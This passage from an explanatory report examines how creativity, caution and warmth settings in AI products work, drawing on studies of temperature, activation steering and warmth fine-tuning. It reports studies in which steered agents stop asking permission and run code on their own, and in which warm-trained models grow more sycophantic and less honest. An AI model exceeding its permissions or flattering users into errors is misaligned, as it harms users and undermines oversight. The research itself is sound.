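But a wide range of ideas doesn't mean the ideas work. One task was to solve practical problems with everyday objects, and the solutions had to be feasible, safe and effective. On these problems, the small model Vicuna 7B had a higher semantic entropy than GPT-4o (2.19 against 2.08) but a lower score for meeting the requirements (0.22 against 0.63). Across all the models and tasks, breadth correlated only weakly with success, so a user who wants useful ideas can't count on getting them by asking for more varied ones. This does not show that raising the temperature is harmless, because Tan and colleagues built the final solutions by taking the likeliest step each time.

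Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found more variety at higher temperatures. They asked the model Qwen3-8B 100 open-ended questions, 15 times each, and counted the answers that differed in substance. At a temperature of 0.6, each set of 15 answers contained only about four different ones, and the number grew as they raised the temperature toward 2. The gain was smaller on multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge and values. Going from 0.6 to 1.0 changed four models' variety scores by −1.0 to +7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and by less than 4 points in all but one case.

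Originality compares a text with what people have already written. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured it as the share of short word sequences in an output that do not occur in the model's training data. Because gibberish would score very well on that measure, they combined it with a quality score from GPT-4o using the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are reasonably high. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a combined "novelty" of 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5.

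In one experiment, researchers varied the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open model, from 0.5 to 2.0 on three tasks: finishing stories, writing lines of poetry and finding unusual uses for tools. Originality rose across the whole range. Novelty rose at first and then fell, because the loss of quality eventually outweighed the gain in originality, and the turning point was different for each task. A creativity slider that covered this range would therefore increase novelty up to a point that depended on the task, and then reduce it. A user who expected every step toward "more creative" to bring more novelty would rank some of the settings in the wrong order.

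### How later training narrows a model's choices

Differences between models explain much of the remaining disagreement. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train this "base" model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later training can make the most likely words so probable that temperature has little effect.

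Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, saw this happen between stages of a single model's training. They began by collecting stories that people on a Reddit forum and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written from the same 44 prompts. A judge, usually automated but sometimes human, read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the judge picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the first story and one of the two others were by people, the judge picked the human one only 31% of the time.

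Thennal and Hatzel tested whether temperature could help by varying it from 0.2 to 1.0 in three versions of OLMo 3 7B, saved after successive stages of training. The rate fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the version that had only learned to imitate sample answers. It barely changed for the two later versions, one trained further on preferred and rejected answers and the other then also trained by reinforcement learning. Even the version that responded to temperature rarely wrote stories that the automated judge found closer to a human's than to another model's. They did not vary the temperature of the large commercial models, so their finding about temperature rests on one small family of models. The judge they used here had agreed with human annotators in 77% of cases.

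The dragon example shows how such a difference can arise. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowers the probability of "cave" from 0.99 to 0.67. If later training raises the score of "cave" to 10 and leaves the others unchanged, its probability stays above 0.999 over the same range, so moving the slider changes almost nothing. At a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 0.98. In a story with 300 such choices, the model would pick something other than the highest-scoring option about five times at a temperature of 2 and almost never at 1.

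That may help to explain why Xu and Zhang found a clear effect in Qwen3-8B, which has also had a lot of later training. They raised the temperature to 2, twice as high as Thennal and Hatzel did, and compared answers to open-ended questions instead of the plots of whole stories. A few unexpected words could turn a short answer into a different one but may change only a detail of a story, such as a character's name.

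Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, varied the amount of later training. They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained it further on novels and stories, and then added back a chosen share of the difference in parameters between the base version and the instruction-trained one. A larger share made the model better at following prompts and finishing its stories, but it also made the stories less varied. A provider could attach a "more creative" slider to this share, but turning it up would also leave more stories unfinished. The version they chose for further work, with a share of 60%, wrote stories that were more varied in genre, tone and style than the ordinary model's, but only 11% of them were complete, compared with 73% of the ordinary model's.

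Further training largely removed that side effect. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded the model for varied sets of stories, but only once the individual stories were good enough. Nearly 99% of the stories were then complete. Stories written for the same prompt differed in meaning, on average, 76% as much as human stories did, up from 42% for the ordinary model. "More creative" can therefore have a substantial intended effect with few drawbacks, though in this case it required more training.

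Padmakumar and colleagues found that later training made OLMo-7B's writing more novel. In its lines of poetry, the share of short word sequences absent from the training data rose from 41% to 71%, and the quality score rose from 0.39 to 0.62. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model can write a story that appears nowhere in its training data and still write nearly the same story every time anyone asks. A father who wants one original bedtime story may be well served by such a model, but he will notice the repetition if he asks for a new one every night.

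### Asking for variety

In their test of cultural variety, Xu and Zhang also compared temperature with an instruction in the prompt, one of the methods behind Bing's modes. In all three sizes of Qwen3, asking for novel answers increased variety more than raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. For the largest model, asking added 13.3 points on questions about values, and the higher temperature added 3.5. But in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, the higher temperature added 7.8 points and asking added only 2.4. Two products could therefore use the same label and the same hidden instruction and still give users quite different results.

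Xu and Zhang's own method had the model reason in a different language for each answer and then reply in English. This increased variety more than the higher temperature did, for every model and on both sets of questions. Few users would guess that a creativity slider might make the model reason in another language, such as Norwegian or Hebrew.

Even strongly worded instructions have had limited success in making whole stories more varied. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the stories written so far for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. The stories from any one model became less alike, but models' stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones.

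### Which current models still accept a temperature

Several leading models no longer let anyone adjust the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* only recommended leaving it at the default of 1.0. Adjusting the temperature had often helped make earlier models more creative or more predictable, but Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default, and lower values may cause the model to repeat itself or do worse at mathematics. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that later model ignores any other value. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that its successor does too, and Google now tells developers to remove the setting from their software.

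Anthropic gives similar advice for its newest public model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting and warns that some values cause an error. Developers had the same problem when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. The later GPT-5.4 accepted other values, but only when its reasoning was switched off. People who run a downloadable model themselves can still set any temperature, because they control how the software picks each word.

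If a model rejects the setting, the error forces the app's developer to notice that the slider has stopped working. If the model ignores it, the app keeps running and users can still move the slider, though it does nothing. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, describes such a case in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter still accepts requests that specify a temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet, but the value has no effect.

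A slider connected to a model that ignores it is a placebo control, meaning that users may believe it works even though it has no effect. Someone who moves the slider and tries again may credit it for a difference that is due to chance. UT Dallas offers Claude and GPT models on a platform with a slider from Precise to Creative, but doesn't tell users which models respond to the slider.

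## Experiments on models: settings labeled "less cautious", and what else steering changes

Three people might choose the same "less cautious" setting to change different behaviors. A novelist wants the assistant to stop refusing her questions about the poison in her detective story. A student wants answers without a disclaimer on each one. A manager wants the AI agent that handles his email to stop asking permission before every message.

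*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 behaviors of AI assistants, at least six of which could be interpreted as caution.

| Behavior | What an assistant with less of it would do |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | Answer a borderline request with little friction |
| Uncertainty disclosure | Answer without saying how sure it is |
| Clarification seeking | Guess what a vague request means |
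| Tool-action gating | Take a destructive or irreversible action without asking first |
| Quantitative caution | Give one precise figure where a range would be more honest |
| Sensitive data minimization | Ask for more personal data than the task needs |

The novelist wants fewer refusals, but she has no reason to want an assistant that deletes files unasked. The provider has to decide which of these behaviors the slider should change, and the others may change too.

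### Gemini's safety filters

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can adjust one kind of caution. Google's *Safety settings* describes filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. In Google AI Studio, a website for trying out the models, a slider sets each filter to Off, Block few, Block some or Block most.

These thresholds are based on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. "Block few" blocks content with a high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" adds medium probability, and "Block most" adds low. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. A developer who assumes that "Block few" stops only the worst content could therefore let a severe passage through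 and block a mild one.

The same label can stand for different rules. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's service for businesses, explains that its filters score probability and severity separately. When developers set a filter in code, the default is to block content if either score reaches the threshold, but the web console uses only the probability score. In one sample rating on that page, a reply has a negligible probability of being hate speech but a low severity, which is one level higher. At the strictest threshold, the default rule in code would block that reply, and the console would let it through.

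For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default, so the sliders start at their least cautious end. A developer who finds one of these models too cautious can't use the sliders to change that. The filters don't cause the model's own refusals, and Google Cloud states that they "don't directly influence the model's behavior". Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, stay on at every setting.

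By the three tests of understanding, this is still a fairly good control. Each stricter step blocks everything the previous step blocked and possibly more, so developers can rank the settings correctly from the labels. They can't tell how much more a step will block, because that depends on what their users write. A filter also has few side effects on the replies it lets through, since it doesn't change how the model writes them. But because it can only block, it returns an error where a careful person might have given a partial answer, and it does nothing about disclaimers or requests for permission.

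### How activation steering works

Activation steering is one way a provider can change those behaviors, and researchers have studied its side effects more systematically than those of most other methods. Ong and colleagues used a standard version of it.

They began by writing roughly 50 pairs of prompts for each behavior. One prompt in each pair brings out the behavior and the other suppresses it. They ran both through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, at the end of each prompt. To get the steering direction, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs. This cancels much of what the prompts have in common, such as their topic.

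Suppose a layer produced only two numbers instead of thousands. If the activations average (7, 9) for the cautious prompts and (4, 5) for the incautious ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8). While the model reads and writes, the software then changes the layer's activations h to

h′ = h + αnv,

where n is the typical length of the activations at that layer and α is the steering coefficient, which a slider could control. If n is 50 and the user asks for less caution, with α = −0.1, the software adds −5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−3, −4), at every word.

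The usable size of α varies widely between models and behaviors. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of coefficients each direction allowed before the text degenerated. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, the limits lay between 0.008 and 0.06 on either side of zero, depending on the behavior. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they lay between 0.3 and 0.8. A coefficient that is mild in one model could turn another's replies into gibberish, so the number would be useless to users as a measure of strength.

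### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

Ong and colleagues steered three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured all 67 behaviors each time. They used 96 prompts in six groups, ranging from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful questions. For each prompt and direction, they tried five coefficients and generated four replies at each, or about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on every behavior, usually from 1 to 4. The result is an effect matrix like the one in the section on theory, except that each entry measures the change across the coefficient's whole range.

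Only 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the behavior they were named for in each Gemma model, and only 47 did in Qwen. If a company had made a slider from every direction without testing them, between a fifth and a third of the sliders would not have reliably changed the behavior they were labeled with.

The directions that did work had many side effects. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviors showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behavior changed about 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (offering help the user did not ask for) affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

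Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. A user might not notice a change of that size in a single trait. But some were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly when it declines a request raised its initiative by 1.09 points and made its advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small check, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

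A single trade-off between elaboration and terseness explained about 64% of the variation in the effect matrix. Directions that increased any one of initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation tended to increase the other two and reduce short, punchy answers. Reply length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the trade-off involved more than word count.

A user who learned to expect more or less elaboration from almost any slider would therefore be right about many of the changes, but would still miss much of what matters for caution. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the elaboration pattern from the data. Harmful-intent detection was among the behaviors least tied to elaboration in the Gemma models, while refusal strictness was closely tied to it in Qwen, so lessons about caution from one model may not carry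 over to another.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. A second judge model, from a different family, agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93 on the replies both scored). But when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings matched well enough to meet the team's own standard on only four. Two models can agree on what counts as being thorough or taking initiative and still differ from the people who would use the slider.

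### Why similar directions can have different effects

Steering can affect two behaviors in opposite ways, depending on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that affected each other in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, nearly all of these pairs kept their signs in both halves.

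Such pairs are a problem for the usual way of predicting side effects, which is to compare two steering directions by their cosine similarity. This number is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on which direction comes first, so it gives the same forecast for both effects. If one effect is positive and the other negative, at least one forecast will be wrong.

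A small example shows how two kinds of steering can affect each other's target behavior in opposite ways. Suppose the model's state has two numbers, x and y. Steering toward thoroughness raises x by 1, and steering toward uncertainty disclosure raises y by 1. Suppose also that a reply's thoroughness is x − y and its uncertainty disclosure is x + y. Each kind of steering then raises the behavior it targets by 1. But steering toward thoroughness also raises disclosure by 1, while steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1. The two directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, and someone relying on it would expect no side effect either way.

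In the real models, the best version of the similarity check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict which kinds of steering would change refusals. A provider could therefore judge a "more concise" direction safe because it looks unrelated to refusal, but end up with a model that refuses less.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

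Ong and colleagues built a forecast that keeps apart what steering does to the model and how a behavior shows up in it. They first had each model write between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies, without steering. From these they trained a probe for each behavior, a simple formula that estimates the judge's score from activations at a later layer. They also fitted a map W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering happens. The forecast effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is the dot product

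(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering direction and rⱼ is the probe. The map carries the push forward through the model, and the probe estimates whether the result looks like more or less of behavior j. Because directions and probes are different objects, the forecast can have opposite signs for the two members of a pair, as in the example.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a direction's side effects without data on that direction's effects. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

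| Basis of the forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definitions of the behaviors | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity of the directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Map and probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The first row matters most for users, who have little besides the wording to judge by. A computer comparison of the written definitions alone gave almost no indication of which behaviors would change together, though people know more about assistants than such a comparison can capture.

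The forecast correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases among the tenth of side effects it expected to be largest. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the forecast's lead over it could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that its rankings are better and that it covers behaviors that have no working direction of their own.

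The method also does not forecast how much a behavior will change. Knowing which behaviors tend to change under any kind of steering was a better way to identify the largest side effects than the forecast was. A provider could therefore use the method to decide what to test before releasing a slider, but not to tell users how much accuracy they would lose with a step toward "less cautious".

### The same label in different models

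The Ong study used one steering method, while *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five on the small open models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It steered the models to refuse less, make fewer unsupported or contradictory claims, or show less bias, and used 18 datasets to check what else changed.

Side effects depended on the combination of method, model and trait. Social behaviors such as sycophancy had the largest losses, up to 76%, while average changes in reasoning were below 2%. A provider that tested a new slider only on exam questions would probably find no side effects.

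Weakening refusals, which is one reading of "less cautious", often made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong a conversation needlessly. Its effect on agreement with toxic statements ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. Users who expect a less cautious model to be more offensive would therefore be right about Llama but wrong about Qwen, and they probably wouldn't expect more flattery from either.

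Steering against false claims had an even less predictable side effect, moving Gemma's answers on political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. Side effects also differed by method within a single model. A slider labeled "fewer made-up facts" could use either of two methods that reduced Llama's invented facts by about the same amount, but one also made Llama contradict the text it was given less often, and the other made it do so more often.

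Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects by steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they were targeting. This worked well for refusals but poorly for bias, where ordinary prompts often triggered the steering too.

### An agent that stops asking

For an AI agent, caution mostly means checking with the user before acting. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of an agent built on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. In each of 50 scenarios, the agent could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user questions. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

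The table gives each direction's effect in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Yap counted the agent as autonomous if it never asked the user anything.

| Steered toward more | Effect on the trait's own measure | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk-taking | +0.40 | +1.29 |
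| Deference | −0.52 | +0.52 |

All five directions made the agent ask less, including the one for deference, which a user would expect to make it ask more. Yap's prompts for deference were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, which may leave little to ask about. Yap concludes that the five directions, despite their different names, mainly control one "agency axis", running from deferring to the user to acting alone. The directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so comparing them would not have revealed this shared effect.

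The conclusion that the traits share an axis is probably too strong for risk-taking and persistence. An agent that does nothing counts as autonomous because it asks no questions. In Yap's reported result for risk-taking, the agent used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Steering for persistence also suppressed questions without increasing other actions. The evidence is better for autonomy, tool use and deference, where the agent took more actions of its own, although the deference measure was just the reverse of the autonomy measure. All of the evidence comes from one model.

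The kind of action also differed with the trait being steered. At the strengths that worked best, an agent steered toward tool use spent 88% of its tool calls on web searches, while steering toward autonomy raised the share of calls that ran code from zero to 48%. A manager who wanted fewer interruptions might accept the web searches but be alarmed that the agent was running code.

Stronger steering sometimes reversed an effect or changed a different behavior. With the tool-use direction, the share of scenarios in which the agent used no tool rose from 38% to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3. With the autonomy direction, the agent asked the user almost no questions at strength 2, but at strength 5 it stopped using tools altogether.

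### Steering compared with prompting

A provider can also use the system prompt to ask the model to be less cautious. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), presumably because steering can change a model's manner but can't supply facts about the life of someone such as Marie Curie.

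Steering also made the replies less coherent than prompting did, with an average coherence of 49 compared with about 88, and they strayed from the question far more often. These averages cover all the trials, which may include strengths that a sensible product would not offer. But Bas and Novak found that as they raised the coefficient, the trait typically strengthened to a peak and then weakened, while coherence kept falling. The top setting of an uncalibrated slider could therefore give the user less of the trait than a lower setting, as well as worse writing.

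In a broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. They measured how clearly replies expressed a chosen concept and combined the losses in fluency, ability and safety into one score. The strongest steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting could, but every method that did so also caused greater side effects. Turning these methods up generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. The 500 concepts came from a catalog of features found inside the model, not a list of personality traits, so the result may not hold for caution.

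Newer techniques may narrow the gap. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering for only a short stretch of the text, sometimes a single token (a word or piece of a word), often keeps much of the control and does less harm to the model's other abilities. Prompting has no built-in strength setting. A provider can write "be slightly less cautious" or "be much less cautious", but how much the resulting behavior differs depends on the model.

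### Side effects of a prompted style

The steering experiments used open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, probably far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Consumer products may not use steering at all. An app that rents another company's model usually has no access to its activations and has to rely on instructions. Providers can also change instructions quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes xAI made to the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" function within one week. The percentages Ong and colleagues measured therefore can't be carried over to a slider in ChatGPT or Gemini.

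Prompts also have side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 style words that researchers often use in chatbot prompts, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert". They added an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response" to the prompts of GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. A judge model then compared each reply with one written without the instruction. If the instruction didn't affect a trait, the styled reply should win on that trait half the time.

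Concise replies won 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. As with steering, two traits could affect each other in opposite ways. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, with a 66% win rate, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

These findings are about how replies appear to a judge, and a correct short answer can look less expert than a long one. A win rate measures only how often one reply beats another, so a slight but consistent difference would score as high as a large one. The replies were opening messages in short conversations, and the judge was a small model. GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects on practical tasks, which suggests that newer commercial models may separate styles better.

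*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested personas in the system prompts of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models. A sarcastic persona significantly raised the ratings for harm and inappropriate communication in all three. The study treats these increases as part of the sarcastic profile, but a user who only wanted dry jokes might not see them that way.

Telling a model to leave everything else alone does not reliably prevent unrequested changes. Chang and colleagues tried this in their rewriting tests, along with giving more detailed instructions and asking the model to explain its edits first, and found these prompt changes ineffective. Generating many versions and keeping the one closest to the request worked much better, but it took extra computation to produce versions the user never saw.

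Cho and colleagues tried naming both traits in the prompt, which sometimes helped. When they asked Qwen to be polite and efficient, its replies beat the neutral ones on politeness 98% of the time, up from 70% when they asked for politeness alone, and efficiency improved too. With Llama, asking for concise and expert replies raised the win rate for expertise from 28% to 71% but lowered the rate for concision from 81% to 48%. Asking only for expertise gave almost exactly the same two figures, so a user who turned up both settings would get about the same result as if they had turned up expertise alone.

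## Experiments on models: settings labeled "warmer"

OpenAI says on its help page for ChatGPT's Characteristics that users keep "the same capabilities" and only adjust the "vibe". More warmth should make ChatGPT sound more sincere and kind, while less should make its tone more neutral but keep replies just as long and complete. OpenAI gives two example replies to someone who wants job interview tips. The warm one opens with "You've got this" and recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and showing curiosity about the team. The cool one recommends researching the company, practicing answers, preparing examples and questions, and confirming the logistics.

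The two samples differ in content as well as tone, since only the cool one mentions researching the company and checking the logistics. But one pair of samples proves little, and interview tips have no single right answer, so the pair can't show whether a warmer ChatGPT makes more mistakes or corrects its users less often. OpenAI makes a similar promise about ChatGPT's personalities, including Friendly, which it describes as warm and chatty. It says that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows.

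### Training five models to sound warmer

The main evidence that warmth can affect accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small. To check that the training had worked, they measured how much more likely a reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

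The researchers then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets.

They also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, but shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. When the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

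Sycophancy accounts for only part of those 11 points. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher), reports that in the same analysis the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points came from the user stating a false belief.

### How the averages relate to "10 to 30 points"

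The study became known for an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, the figure given in both its abstract and the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. That range fits the worst combinations of model and situation, so the averages are lower. The table shows each model's average increase in errors across the four question sets, in percentage points.

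| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Only Qwen's increase came close to 30 points, and only when the user was both sad and mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 18 situations, for a total of 90 combinations of model and situation. The increase reached 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all with Qwen or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's increase never exceeded about 8 points.

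The finding about sadness also depends on the model. Sadness widened the gap in Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Warm assistants were therefore riskiest for unhappy users in only three of these five models, which the average does not show.

Smaller increases can still matter. On plain questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8.2% to 12.2%, which is about half again as many errors. That is about one more wrong answer in 25, which a user would be unlikely to notice from experience, especially since people usually ask a chatbot things they don't already know.

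### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

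In the most informative check, the researchers trained GPT-4o, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts dropped in the warm rewriting would have been missing from the cold replies too.

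The woman with the business plan set warmth to Less. Even if her setting worked like cold training, she could not count on more accurate replies, because on plain questions cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 7 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.

It is less clear which part of the warm style caused the harm. The instructions for the warm rewrites were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. The instructions for the cold rewrites were to be concise and direct. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate opinions, while one that learns only to use a friendly greeting might not.

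Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was the cause. They argue that the comparison needs models trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way, using about ten times as many conversations, and trained warm versions for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models, on the question sets that both studies used and scored similarly.

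| Question set | Before training | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Trivia | 56.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Medicine | 64.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 |

Accuracy fell by about 6 points whether the replies were warm or not. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from training on chat logs that have little in common with the test questions.

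This objection is serious for the small models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained no cold version of Llama-8B, whose general knowledge suffered, or of Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions. The objection is weaker for the three larger models, whose cold versions should also have deteriorated if the conversations had caused the errors.

The two studies also used different question formats. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the questions on misconceptions and medicine. In the Oxford study, most warm models did as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions and made their extra errors when writing answers freely. A model that picks the right option from a list may still give a less clear answer when comforting a worried person. Both studies used open-ended trivia questions. On these, training the small models on warm replies instead of unchanged ones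 left Llama and Qwen 4 points less accurate but DeepSeek's model 9 points more accurate.

In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the original models already agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. Warmth could not have raised that rate much, so the test provides little evidence about whether warm models are more sycophantic.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that constant warmth makes models less honest. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test questions, which avoided most of the earlier damage. One version was warm on every subject. The other was direct about mathematics, firm when a user was mistaken, professional about medicine and warm only with people who needed emotional support. The researchers then tested whether each model, under pressure, would contradict the beliefs it otherwise stated. The always-warm versions scored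 lower for honesty than the original models in all three cases, and lower than the versions with a varied tone.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reused the Oxford instructions for warm rewriting on four open models. General knowledge declined modestly in all four, and safety weakened, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found little change in refusals. The side effects of warmth training thus seem to vary with the model and the test, as do those of activation steering.

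### Asking for warmth in the system prompt

A consumer setting may add an instruction to the system prompt instead of using a retrained model. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, using much the same description of warmth. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. The preprint gives the change in accuracy for two of the models, in percentage points.

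| Situation | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | +4.4 | −4.1 |
| User is sad | +2.1 | −5.1 |
| User states a false belief | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Both | −3.7 | −10.3 |

The same instruction made Llama more accurate on plain questions and Qwen less accurate. Both models did worst when the user was sad and mistaken, but their losses in accuracy differed considerably. A user who learned what "warmer" does in one product could not assume it does the same in another.

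Shi and colleagues came closer to testing a slider. They gave GPT-4o-mini four prompts, ranging from one that discouraged emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. Its score on school mathematics problems fell with each increase in warmth, from 91.5% to 84.6%. They also tried a prompt modeled on the Oxford one, which asked for warmth in every reply. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. In Llama-8B, it raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

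The gain in mathematics probably has little to do with warmth. The same Llama model scored 77% on the same kind of problem when Ibrahim and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Shi and colleagues suspect that their long, detailed prompt led the model to reason more.

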